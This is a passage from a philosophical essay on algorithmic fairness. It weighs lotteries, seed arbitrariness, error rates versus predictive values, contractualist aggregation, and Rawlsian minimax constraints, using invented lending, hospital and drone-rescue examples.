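Lotteries can be a fair way to distribute something scarce. Castro and Loi's *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* quotes Broome's view that "fairness requires that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". If two patients have equal claims to a single kidney, the hospital can't satisfy both claims equally without wasting the kidney. But it can go some way towards treating the patients equally by giving each the same chance of receiving it. The patient who loses then has no grounds to complain that the hospital treated her unfairly.

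The draw under Rule 2 also gives equal chances to people with equal scores, but the lender isn't short of money. Castro, in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, describes a hospital that gives each of the two patients a 49% chance of the kidney and destroys it the other 2% of the time. The patients' chances are equal, so the draw is no less fair in Broome's sense. Broome would reject it because it risks wasting a kidney that someone needs. Rule 2 has a similar flaw: the lender could approve all 200 people in A's middle band, but it refuses 122 of them and offers their loans to no one else. (The comparison is harsh, since 49 of the 122 would have defaulted and are better off without a loan.)

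Someone who accepted a lottery in advance might still object once she has lost. The philosopher Frances Kamm considers a town that wants its ambulance to speed because this will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Kamm thinks the town may allow this, since it improves everyone's chances of survival. But she thinks the town must not prevent the driver from braking for a particular pedestrian, even if five patients would die as a result, because by then the risk is no longer in that pedestrian's interest. James Lenman concludes more generally that a policy has to be acceptable to each person at every time.

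If that were true of all lotteries, the patient who lost the draw for the kidney could demand another draw, and so could the next loser. A lottery can settle conflicting claims only if people have to accept the result. So the woman who loses under Rule 2 can complain that the lender had no good reason to hold the lottery, but not merely that she lost.

### Equally fair models that refuse different people

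A lender may also run a kind of lottery without meaning to. Training a model often involves random choices, which depend on a starting number called a seed. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, trained models that predicted students' performance and differed only in their seeds. The models mostly agreed about each student until the researchers applied a method for reducing the gaps in error rates between groups. The adjusted models were about equally fair and accurate, but they agreed consistently about only half of the students, and for 20% of the students the prediction was like a coin flip.

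The researchers found the same problem in data from Brazil's college entrance exam. Fairness methods reduced the average gap in error rates between racial groups from 28 percentage points to 4, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But two of the methods made the scores of about half the candidates depend much more on the random seed. The problem isn't inevitable, because a third method produced models that gave the same result for about 90% of the candidates.

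Long and colleagues use a simple example to show how a fairness constraint can increase disagreement between acceptable models, even though it might be expected to reduce disagreement by leaving fewer of them. In the example, the threshold with the fewest errors has an error-rate gap of 0.15, but the constraint allows only 0.10. Once the constraint rules out that threshold, two others tie for the fewest errors. Anyone whose score falls between the two is accepted under one and rejected under the other, and the designer has no reason based on fairness or accuracy to prefer either threshold.

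The choice of fairness method matters too. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) used several methods to make models fairer on five datasets and compared whose decisions changed. The resulting models were similarly accurate and fair, but of the people whose decisions changed under at least one method, fewer than 9% were affected by every method. Any two methods would probably overlap more than that, but the choice between them still determines who loses a loan.

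Even a single method can change different people's decisions from run to run. On the *Adult* income data, one method changed about 19% of decisions in an average run, but only 0.06% of people had their decisions changed in all ten runs. Another method, which involved no randomness, changed the same 11% every time.

These accidental lotteries are harder to defend than an open draw. Under Rule 2, the lender can tell a refused applicant that everyone in A with her score had the same chance. When the result depends on a seed, some people get the same decision from every model and others face something like a coin flip, though no one decided that they should. The lender may also explain a refusal by citing the applicant's income or debts, even though an equally good model would have approved her with the same income and debts.

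Deborah Hellman and Kathleen Creel think a single arbitrary decision need not wrong anyone. In their abstract for the *Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), they argue that the moral problem arises when many institutions use the same algorithm, because it may shut the same people out everywhere. Suppose three lenders follow Rule 2. If they share one draw, all three refuse 61% of people in A's middle band, compared with about 23% if each lender holds its own draw. With separate draws, however, more people in A would get a loan somewhere, and some of the gap between the groups would return.

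Long and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of many models. In the Brazilian data, averaging 30 of them made the scores about as stable as they had been before the fairness method was applied, and the gap between the groups remained small. An applicant's result would then depend less on the seed. But this doesn't answer Hellman and Creel's objection, because if every lender used the same average, they would all consistently refuse the same people.

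### Which statistic measures a person's risk

Under Rule 1, 20% of the people the lender refuses in each group would have repaid. By this measure, members of A and B seem to run the same risk of a mistaken refusal. But the lender refuses 7.7% of the people in A who would repay and 21.7% of such people in B, so by this second measure the risk seems almost three times as high in B.

Hinsch argues for the first kind of measure, called a predictive value, which measures how often a given prediction is right. An error rate such as 21.7% applies only to people who would repay, and the lender doesn't know who they are. Hinsch also appeals to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that an estimate should use all the available evidence, which here includes the applicant's score. Once the lender has decided to refuse someone, its best estimate of the chance that this is a mistake is 20% in either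 group. Multiplying the error rate by the share of people who would repay gives an average applicant a 5% risk of a mistaken refusal in A and a 10% risk in B, but these figures don't take the applicant's score into account.

Hinsch also argues that a gap in error rates is hard to interpret, because it may show that a system is less reliable for one group or may only reflect different base rates. Error rates can also match by coincidence, when differences in reliability and base rates cancel out. He concludes that we have to look at predictive values before we can interpret the error rates.

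An applicant may know more about himself than the lender does. Hinsch gives the similar example of an airline passenger who knows that he isn't carrying a bomb. For him, the risk of a false alarm is the share of harmless passengers whom the system flags. The security staff can't rely on his word, so they estimate his risk differently. Hinsch denies that they must always adopt the passenger's point of view, and says that a bank may predict better than its customers whether they will repay.

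This is a good reason for the bank not to take applicants at their word, but it doesn't show that their point of view is irrelevant to whether they could reasonably reject the bank's rule. Contractualists ask what a person in a certain position could say on her own behalf. A reliable borrower whom the bank refuses is in such a position, even if the bank can't tell which applicants are reliable.

Carnap's principle also supports calibration, a different standard from the one Hinsch draws from it. The lender knows each applicant's band as well as whether it approved her. Within each band, borrowers in A and B are equally likely to repay. An approval has lower predictive value in B only because a larger share of B's approved applicants come from the middle band. Someone who used all the evidence would ask whether the score is calibrated, which it is, and would see nothing unfair in this difference.

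Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, gives an example in which equal predictive values seem to be the wrong aim. Five hundred men and 500 women apply for a job. Because of past sexism, 180 of the men are qualified and only 20 of the women are. A hiring committee judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones correctly, regardless of sex:

| | Men | Women |
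|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 180 | 20 |
| Judged qualified | 194 | 66 |
| Judged qualified and really are | 162 | 18 |
| Favourable judgements that are right | 84% | 27% |

The error rates are equal, but the predictive values differ widely. If researchers sent the committee identical applications under men's and women's names, they would find no bias. To bring the predictive values closer together, the committee would have to judge men more leniently or women more strictly. Lippert-Rasmussen finds it implausible that fairness to men requires this. Most of the rejected men who could complain about the present procedure aren't qualified, while a stricter standard for women would harm some qualified women.

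He admits that his argument is inconclusive. It is a strong objection to the view that predictive values must always be equal, but it doesn't show that error rates must be. The committee may be fair because it treats an application the same way whether it comes from a man or a woman, and the equal error rates may only be a result of that.

### Hellman's case for error rates

In "Measuring Algorithmic Fairness" (2020), Hellman defends using error rates to assess fairness. She argues that predictive values concern what a decision-maker should believe about people, whereas fairness concerns how the decision-maker should treat them. A lender, for example, has to decide how many good borrowers it will refuse in order to avoid bad loans. If it makes this trade-off differently for different groups, it may be giving one group's interests less weight. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of wrongful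 refusals to bad loans across groups, and treats a difference as a sign of possible unfairness.

Under Rule 1, the lender approves people in both groups whenever their chance of repaying is above 50%, so it gives mistaken refusals and bad loans the same weight in each. In A, it wrongly refuses 40 people and approves 120 who default, or three bad loans for each mistaken refusal. In B, it wrongly refuses 20 and approves 28 who default, or 1.4 bad loans for each mistaken refusal. The ratio is lower in B because more of B's applicants are in the low band, not because the lender is more willing to turn away good borrowers there.

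A difference between groups on Hellman's measure is therefore a reason to ask why they differ, and the answer may show that the lender did nothing wrong. The measure may be more useful where decision-makers strike the balance differently for different groups, for instance by demanding stronger evidence before they believe one group's reports of symptoms. Thomas Grote and Geoff Keeling argue in another abstract from the *Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness* that her measure is the best one for medicine, although they don't think any formal measure is enough.

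A third abstract from the workshop helps explain why the two sides disagree. Michele Loi, Hoda Heidari and Anders Herlitz propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies an outcome should have the same statistical prospects, regardless of morally irrelevant traits. If the fact that someone would repay justifies giving her a loan, good borrowers in A and B should have the same chance of getting one, which means equal true positive rates. If the decision instead justifies later benefits and harms, people who receive the same decision should have the same chance of a good outcome, which means equal predictive values. So we can't choose between the statistics without deciding what gives someone a claim to a loan.

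### Fair chances

Sune Holm has used Broome's theory to argue for equal error rates. On his account, as Castro and Loi explain it, claims depend on what is true of people and not on what a system predicts, so everyone who would repay a loan has an equal claim to one. The lender can't satisfy all these claims because it doesn't know who would repay. The next best thing is to give everyone with a claim an equal chance of getting a loan, and Holm thinks that equal error rates do this.

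Castro and Loi reply that an error rate is a ratio for a group, not any member's chance of an error. Most scoring systems always give the same result for the same information, so an applicant's chance of refusal is in effect either 0 or 1. Under Rule 1, an applicant's band decides the result, so no good borrower in B has a 21.7% chance of refusal. Rule 3 makes the error rate 7.7% in both groups, but a good borrower in the low band still has a 35% chance of refusal if she belongs to B and a 100% chance if she belongs to A.

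The problem can also arise when a system's decisions are unpredictable. Castro and Loi imagine a system that distributes a good partly by chance, at equal rates to men and women and at equal rates to Black and white people. Black women could still have a lower chance of receiving the good than anyone else.

Holm could answer that he means a person's chances given limited information. Someone who knew only that she belonged to B and would repay should estimate her risk of refusal at 21.7%. But it is unclear why her complaint should depend on what she would think if she didn't know her income, debts or score. Rüger's objection to the ex ante view applies here too, since hiding information about people doesn't seem to change what others owe them.

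Castro tries to save the connection with Broome by asking what would have happened if a person had been different in some irrelevant way. Suppose a patient with friends at the hospital wins a kidney in a draw whose result was already determined. The draw was still fair, provided the losers would also have lost if they had been the ones with friends there.

He applies the same test to a law school that admits applicants whose predicted average grade is above 3.7. A white man has an undergraduate average of 3.5 and an admission test score of 150, so the school predicts a 3.8 and admits him. A Black woman who is just as able and hard-working has a 3.0 and a 145 because of racism and sexism. The school predicts a 3.5 and rejects her. If only ability and hard work give people a claim to a place, the school has treated equal claims unequally, even though it never considered race or sex.

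This test shows more clearly than the error rates what a member of B could object to. She can say that she would have had a higher score, and a loan, if she had belonged to A. Castro thinks a gap in error rates can be evidence that a system is responding to race or sex, though, as with Hedden's coins, the gap isn't a complaint in itself. A regulator who found that the lender refused 21.7% of good borrowers in B and 7.7% in A would have good reason to find out why so many good borrowers in B were in the low band. If the score was counting something irrelevant against them, the regulator could require the lender to correct it, which would help those borrowers without making anyone in A enter a lottery.

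## Whether numbers count when people's complaints conflict

When contractualists compare complaints one at a time, the number of people who share a complaint makes no difference. Scanlon illustrated the appeal of this with an example quoted in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. It has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, interrupting a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if he waits.

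A utilitarian weighs Jones's pain against the viewers' total enjoyment, so with enough viewers Jones has to wait. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, because no viewer could say on her own behalf that missing fifteen minutes of football is as bad as an hour of electric shocks, and the viewers can't combine their complaints. Bertram doubts that most people would agree, but the case at least shows why it matters whether small losses can be added up.

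The same problem arises with a predictive system's mistakes. A contractualist who ignores numbers altogether has no reason to prefer a system that makes 200 serious mistakes to one that makes 2,000. But if she counts every mistake equally, enough trivial ones will outweigh a fatal one.

### One life or five

Ignoring numbers is much harder to accept when everyone's complaint is equally serious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case based on Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). The tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. Most people think she should save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin. He thought we show equal concern for people by giving each an equal chance of survival, and the sixth swimmer has no chance if the lifeguard always saves the larger group.

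Contractualists seem to have to agree with him. The sixth swimmer's objection to drowning is as strong as that of any of the five. None of the five can strengthen her objection by mentioning the other four, because their deaths don't happen to her. A coin toss gives everyone a 50% chance, and any other method gives someone less. It follows the principle Bradley calls "Equal Greatest Chance," that each person should have the greatest chance of survival that everyone else can have too.

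Flipping the coin saves three people on average, while going straight to the larger rock saves five. Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, counted this loss among the reasons for letting people object not only on their own behalf.

### Scanlon's tie-breaking argument

Scanlon wanted to show, without adding up claims, that the lifeguard must save the five. If there were one swimmer on each rock, their claims would be equal and tossing a coin would be fair. Now suppose four more swimmers join one of them. If the lifeguard still tosses a coin, she acts as if the four weren't there, and each of the four can object that their own life has made no difference to the decision. Scanlon's argument is that the first two claims balance and an additional claim breaks the tie.

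Otsuka (2000) replied in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* that this brings aggregation back. An additional swimmer's claim is no stronger than the claim of the swimmer on the other rock. It breaks the tie only when combined with the claim of someone else on the same rock, and contractualists are not supposed to combine people's claims.

Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's 2002 remark that this part of his theory "seemed to me least satisfactory". Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, accepts Otsuka's objection and says that his earlier view was mistaken. He had compared each person's objection with only the strongest objection on the other side, but a justifiable principle has to take everyone's reasons into account.

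His new argument uses the idea that equal reasons can counterbalance each other. Suppose A is alone on one rock, and B and C are on the other.

- Could A reasonably reject a principle that lets the lifeguard save B and C? B's reason to want rescue counterbalances A's. Nothing counterbalances C's, so A could not.
- Could B reasonably reject a principle that lets the lifeguard save A instead? If B gets her way, A dies but C lives. C's reason counterbalances A's, so nothing is left to oppose B's own reason, and B could reject the principle. So could C.

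The lifeguard must therefore save B and C, and if she saves A she wrongs them both. C's presence on B's rock reduces what other people lose overall if B is saved, which contractualists have good reason to consider, but it doesn't strengthen B's own complaint. This answers a critic who might say that B wins only because C is there, so the argument relies on the group's claim after all.

The argument works only if everyone stands to lose the same thing. When the losses differ, contractualists need to know, for example, how many cases of paraplegia counterbalance one death. Scanlon says he knows of no satisfactory general account of this.

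They also need to know which losses can break a tie. Frances Kamm imagines a choice between saving one person's life and saving another person's life while also curing a sore throat. If any additional claim can break a tie, the second person is saved because of the sore throat. Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, find this disrespectful because the first person would have to give up a 50% chance of living, which no number of sore throats can outweigh.

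### Adding up claims of similar strength

Limited aggregation is the view that we may add up weaker claims to outweigh a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. Mann (2026), who defends it, gives the example that no number of mild headaches can outweigh a premature death. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, argues for a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims, which also explains why many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death. *On Limited Aggregation* sets out its five parts:

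1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if we can't satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. We should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, with stronger claims counting for more.

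In a simple numerical version, a claim of strength s counts only if

s ≥ r × (strength of the strongest competing claim)

for some fraction r. If r is 1/10 and a claim to life has a strength of 100, claims below 10 don't count against it, however many there are. If r is 0, all claims count and we simply add them up.

Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, argues for a cutoff on the grounds that we should count someone's claim if we could sympathise with her wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can easily sympathise with a woman who would rather keep the use of her legs than save a stranger's life, but we would find it much harder to sympathise with a viewer who wants Jones to go on suffering so that she can watch the match.

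The third part of the principle helps with a pair of cases that Parfit used against Scanlon. In the first, Blue faces 100 days of pain and many other people face 10 days each. A doctor can cure either Blue or all the others. In the second, everyone faces 100 days, and the doctor can either spare Blue all 100 days or spare everyone, including Blue, 10 days. Comparing complaints one at a time favours helping Blue alone in both cases. Parfit thought most people would accept that answer in the first case, but that it was clearly wrong in the second. Limited aggregation can treat the cases differently because the other people in the second case start out as badly off as Blue. Their claims to be spared 10 days are therefore stronger, and may be strong enough to count.

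### Objections to limited aggregation

Supporters of the view disagree about where the cutoff should be. Voorhoeve would let many people's claims to avoid a severe disability outweigh one person's claim to life. Kamm has argued that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia can't outweigh that claim. Alec Walen has suggested that a claim's weight might decrease gradually as the gap in strength grows, but would still reach zero at some point.

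A more technical objection is that adding patients can reverse a decision in strange ways. Suppose r is 1/10 and a hospital can treat only one of two groups. Group X contains one person who will otherwise lose a leg, a claim of strength 30. Group Y contains ten people with broken fingers, each with a claim of 5. These claims are relevant to the loss of a leg, so Y wins by 50 to 30. Then someone who will otherwise be paralysed, with a claim of 90, joins X, while someone who will otherwise die, with a claim of 100, and another person with a broken finger join Y. The broken fingers are now too minor to count, and X wins by 120 to 100. Y loses as a result of the additions, even though it gained more claims than X, including the strongest one. If the hospital had decided about the original and new patients separately, it would have chosen Y's side both times.

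Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, says that Joe Horton considers problems of this kind fatal to limited aggregation. Horton argues that every version of the view has one of two problems. Either adding claims to both groups can make the losing group win, even though it gained fewer and weaker claims, or two groups that each win separately can lose when combined. Hart denies that this is fatal. A defender can say that a person with a broken finger may reasonably ask to be helped before someone whose leg is at stake, but has to withdraw the request when a life is at stake.

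Even so, this makes predictive systems awkward to evaluate, because whether minor errors count can depend on which decisions an auditor groups together. An auditor reviewing one clinic's decisions might count its minor errors, while one reviewing the whole country's would find a few deaths and ignore the minor errors. To avoid this, auditors would have to agree on the grouping in advance.

Scanlon now thinks it was a mistake to handle the transmitter room case by banning aggregation. He prefers to ask whether the viewers' reasons are relevant, which he thinks depends on more than how serious they are. If the station has promised viewers an uninterrupted match, it should consider how many are watching when it schedules routine maintenance, because maintenance doesn't cancel its obligations to them. Jones's pain cancels those obligations, so there are none left to add up. Scanlon admits that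 whether a reason is relevant is, broadly speaking, a moral question. This makes the theory less able to explain right and wrong without relying on other moral judgments, though he thinks it is clearly the best way to understand such cases.

### The drone rescue case

Hertweck and colleagues describe a flood in a city and its suburbs. Most of the orange group live in the city, and most of the green group live in the suburbs. An algorithm decides where to send rescue drones. A flight is much more likely to succeed in the densely populated city, so an algorithm that maximises the number of lives saved sends most of the drones there. An orange person's chance of rescue might then be ten times a green person's.

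Suppose that 100 people are at risk in the city and 100 in the suburbs, and that there are 100 flights, each of which can save one person. Flights succeed 50% of the time in the city and 5% of the time in the suburbs.

| Flights to city and suburbs | Chance of rescue in city | Chance of rescue in suburbs | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| 90 and 10 | 45% | 0.5% | 45.5 |
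| 50 and 50 | 25% | 2.5% | 27.5 |
| About 9 and 91 | 4.5% | 4.5% | About 9 |

Splitting the flights evenly between the city and the suburbs still leaves people in the city ten times as likely to survive. Giving everyone the same chance of survival requires sending about 91 flights to the suburbs, and about 41 more people then die than if every drone goes to the city.

Utilitarians would send every drone to the city. So would anyone who accepts limited aggregation, because everyone has a claim to life, so all the claims are relevant. Scanlon's new argument leads to the same answer. Compared with giving everyone an equal chance, sending every drone to the city saves about 45 more people there and about five fewer in the suburbs. The five claims counterbalance five of the 45, leaving about 40 unopposed.

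Taurek's view favours equal chances, but the argument for them is weaker in the drone case than in the rocks case. If the lifeguard tosses a coin instead of saving the five, each of the five loses as much chance of survival as the sixth swimmer gains. If the drones give everyone an equal chance, each person in the city loses about 45 percentage points and each person in the suburbs gains only 4.5. The city residents therefore have the stronger ex ante complaint, even if we don't add up complaints across people. A defender of equal chances has to hold that the lowest chance anyone has matters more than how much each person stands to lose.

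Hertweck and colleagues think the best algorithm would give up some rescues to make the groups' chances more equal. They argue that everyone needs rescue equally and that, in matters of life and death, no one should be held responsible for living somewhere sparsely populated. Differences in merit, need or responsibility therefore can't justify the difference in people's chances. But they also accept a moral reason to save more lives, which they treat as a consideration of efficiency to be balanced against fair distribution. They admit that this example is less robust than their case of the perfect predictor. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, similarly denies that we must choose between counting lives and giving people equal chances.

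With the figures in the table, a compromise is hard to defend. If ten flights go to the suburbs, five more people die in the city and, on average, half a life is saved in the suburbs. A person in the suburbs gets a one in 200 chance of being saved, which is unlikely to comfort her much. It also gives her hardly any security that help could come, and Scanlon counts security among the reasons people have for wanting a principle.

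If flights to the suburbs succeeded 40% of the time, however, equal chances would save about 44 people rather than 50, and everyone would have a 22% chance of survival. People in the city would lose 28 percentage points and people in the suburbs would gain 22. These complaints are close enough that a concern for fair chances could reasonably decide between them. Whether demographic parity is justifiable therefore depends heavily on how many fewer people it saves, which Hertweck and colleagues leave open.

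### When total accuracy matters to a contractualist

If contractualists may count claims of similar strength, they can sometimes defend a rule because it makes fewer errors. None of these philosophers discusses lending, but their arguments can help with the choice between Rule 1 and Rule 3, which the lender could not settle by comparing complaints one at a time. If missing a good loan is as bad as defaulting, the objections of the 13 good borrowers whom Rule 3 helps offset those of 13 of the 52 additional defaulters, leaving 39. By the same reasoning, 24 of the 73 people who lose a good loan under Rule 2 have objections that are not offset. These remainders equal the number of extra errors each constraint causes.

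This defence of Rule 1 depends on the objections being equally strong. A defaulter's objection might be weaker than a refused borrower's, perhaps because he knew the odds. Rule 3 would be preferable if the defaulter's objection were relevant but less than a quarter as strong, or if it were too weak to be relevant at all.

Medical errors differ far more in seriousness. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients for cancer, and that 100 people in each of two groups have it. The hospital can choose between three systems, again with invented figures:

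| | Missed cancers, A and B | Needless follow-up tests | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 4 and 10 | 500 | 514 |
| System 2 | 9 and 9 | 400 | 418 |
| System 3 | 4 and 4 | 1,500 | 1,508 |

Systems 2 and 3 each have equal true positive rates for A and B. System 2 has the highest total accuracy but misses the most cancers. System 3 makes nearly three times as many errors as System 1, but it finds six more cancers in B without missing any more in A.

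If a follow-up is only a blood test and a few anxious days, someone who accepts limited aggregation would choose System 3, because the extra tests are too minor to count against a potentially fatal cancer. She would still compare how many cancers each system misses, because those harms are similar in weight. She would therefore prefer System 1 to System 2, even though System 2 is more accurate and treats the groups equally. A utilitarian would choose System 3 only if missing a cancer is at least as bad as about 167 needless tests.

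Suppose instead that the follow-up is an operation, and that the 1,000 extra operations under System 3 leave 20 healthy people with lasting injuries. If each injury is half as bad as a missed cancer, it is clearly relevant, and the 20 injuries outweigh the six cancers, so System 1 would be better than System 3.

Even if no number of blood tests can outweigh a missed cancer, it may not follow that the hospital should test everyone, however low their risk. The tests take up staff and money that could save other patients, whose claims are just as serious. Scanlon also points out that small burdens can add up within one person's life. A principle that required a test for every tiny risk would apply to every disease, so a healthy patient might have to undergo hundreds of tests. She could object to that without adding her complaint to anyone else's.

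## Rawls's priority for the worst off, applied to groups

Under limited aggregation, many people who are fairly well off can still outweigh one person who has much less. Rawls gave the least advantaged a firmer priority. Computer scientists have used his idea to design constraints that do not require any statistic to be equal between groups.

### The original position and the difference principle

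Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they couldn't tailor the principles to their own advantage. In his original position, free and equal people agree on principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). They know general facts about human society but nothing about their own characteristics or circumstances. Since any of them might turn out to be poor, each has reason to care how the society treats poor people.

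Rawls argued that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone equal basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and only if the inequalities are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This last condition, the difference principle, ranks below the others, so a society may not take away basic liberties to raise the lowest incomes.

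The difference principle can permit large inequalities. Barsotti and Koçer (2022), in *MinMax fairness*, give the example of paying surgeons more, which may help less fortunate people if everyone has access to health care. But if another arrangement would make the least advantaged better off, the principle favours that arrangement, however much other people lose. Rawls also had a version that breaks ties and never favours levelling down. If two societies are equally good for the worst-off person, we compare the second worst-off, and so on.

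### Harsanyi's argument for average utility

Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment before Rawls did, but he reached a utilitarian conclusion. His argument runs as follows:

1. Someone choosing impartially does not know which of n people she will be.
2. She should treat each possibility as equally likely.
3. A rational person facing uncertainty maximises her expected utility.
4. So she should choose the society in which this sum is greatest:

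(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ = Σuᵢ/n

This is the average utility. If the number of people is fixed, the society with the highest average also has the highest total. In the lending example, if a default does as much harm as a repaid loan does good, someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 applicants would therefore choose Rule 1, as a utilitarian would.

Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that Rawls reached a different conclusion because he used a bad decision rule. Under the maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose a New Yorker can take either a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent job in Chicago that she would have to fly to. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin she should stay, however small the risk.

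Harsanyi thought the difference principle had unacceptable results. In his example, two patients have pneumonia, and a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy. The other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi took the difference principle to favour the cancer patient, as the worse off of the two, even though the drug would do the other patient far more good.

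Rawls defended giving priority to the worst off by appealing to Kant's idea that we must treat people as ends and not merely as means. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a resource he has no prior right to is not using him as a means. He added that if it were, ignoring one patient's important need to meet another's minor one would be a worse case of it.

Some of these examples don't count against Rawls. He did not recommend maximin for everyday choices such as taking a job. He also defined the least advantaged as a class of people who take part in economic life, such as unskilled workers, and left medical care to other principles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*. But Harsanyi's main worry remains, because the principle still lets a tiny gain for the least advantaged class outweigh a huge loss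 to everyone above it.

### Why Rawls rejected the argument

Rawls objected to the second step because people behind the veil have no evidence that they are equally likely to be anyone. They would assign equal probabilities only because they know nothing, which he thought too weak a basis for a final decision affecting their whole lives and their descendants. They also have to be able to keep the agreement however things turn out, and someone who gambled on average utility and ended up without basic liberties might be unable to.

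His other objection is closer to the separateness of persons. In an ordinary expected-value calculation, one person judges all the outcomes by her own aims, but in Harsanyi's sum each outcome has the value a different person would give it. The chooser must be willing to become anyone and adopt that person's aims, as if she had none of her own. Rawls called such choosers "bare-persons". He thought real people have fundamental interests they would refuse to put at risk in this way, even if they did not yet know exactly what those interests were.

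Johan Gustafsson has argued that people behind the veil of ignorance would not choose the difference principle. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that his models rest on the assumption that a group should choose as a rational individual would, which begs the question in favour of utilitarianism. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about morality more than about probability. He takes Rawls's model to represent autonomy and reciprocity, and Harsanyi's to represent impersonality.

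Rawls's objections are weaker when the choice concerns a lender and not a whole society. The lender knows how many applicants are in each band and how many of them will repay, so the probabilities rest on evidence. The applicants also want much the same thing, a loan they can repay. Rawls allowed that utility might guide lesser questions of policy if each decision had a small, temporary effect and the gains and losses evened out over time. But they may not even out in lending, since a low score can lead to repeated refusals.

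### A welfare constraint behind the veil

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, ask the designer of a predictive system to imagine being one of the people it judges, without knowing which one. Let b_i be the benefit that person i gets from the system's decision. The designer then chooses the model h that solves

minimise L(h), subject to (1/n) Σ b_i^α ≥ τ

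L(h) is the model's prediction loss and τ is the lowest average utility the designer will accept. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so extra benefit counts for less when someone already has a lot. A lower α means more aversion to risk.

Heidari and colleagues take the veil of ignorance from Rawls, but their constraint uses an average across people, which is closer to Harsanyi. Suppose one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Heidari and colleagues prefer the unequal model because four people gain a good deal and one loses very little. Under the difference principle, the equal model would be better because its worst-off person gets 0.8 rather than 0.78. Their measure belongs to the alpha fairness family, though their α runs in the opposite direction, and that family agrees with the difference principle only in the limit. Rawls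 noted a similar connection, that average utility comes to resemble his principle as people become more averse to risk.

Heidari and colleagues tested the constraint on the COMPAS data. They gave a benefit of 0 to a defendant whom the model wrongly labels a likely reoffender, 1 to anyone it labels correctly, and 1.5 to a reoffender it labels safe. Raising τ reduced inequality between individuals and narrowed the racial gaps in error rates, but lowered accuracy. When τ was very high, almost everyone received the favourable label.

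The result depends heavily on the benefits the designer assigns. Applying the measure to the lending example, with α = 1/2, gives these averages:

| Benefits | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Approve everyone | Approve only the high band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal 0, correct decision 1, loan that ends in default 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.79 |
| Default 0, refusal 1, repaid loan 2 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 1.12 |

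The upper row uses the benefits from the COMPAS experiment, which count any loan as good for the borrower. The lower row counts a default as worse than a refusal, which exactly reverses the ranking. Neither version takes group membership into account. A lender that had to reach an average of 0.98 on the upper measure could do so by approving about 18 more people from the low band, and all of them could be in A.

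### Minimax group fairness

Minimax group fairness applies Rawls's priority to groups directly. If e_g(h) is the average error of model h for group g, the designer looks for

min over h of [ max over g of e_g(h) ]

She chooses the model whose worst-served group has the lowest error. Barsotti and Koçer derive their version from the maximin rule and implement it by giving extra weight in training to cases the model gets wrong. One advantage they see over parity constraints is that the designer need not decide beforehand which characteristics to protect. People may be vulnerable, for example, because of a disability that no one recorded.

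Their verbal definition, however, calls a model fair if it makes no more systematic errors for any subgroup than for the others. This sounds like equality, which is a different aim from minimax. For example, ignoring the hospital's test makes the errors for Red and Blue patients equal, but minimax favours keeping the test because Blue patients, the worse-served group, do even worse without it.

The lender's Rule 1 is already minimax in total error (20% in A and 24% in B), because it makes as few mistakes in each group as the scores allow. On this reading, Rawls gives the regulator no reason to require parity. Rule 2 raises the error in A to 23%, but the maximum stays at 24%, so plain minimax ranks the two rules equally. The tie-breaking version of the difference principle ranks Rule 1 higher, because A does better under it and B does no worse.

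The answer changes if the designer measures how badly off a group is in some other way:

| Measure, for A and B | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Lowest maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions that are wrong | 20% and 24% | 23% and 24% | 20% and 43% | Rules 1 and 2 |
| Would-be repayers refused | 7.7% and 21.7% | 21.7% and 21.7% | 7.7% and 7.7% | Rule 3 |
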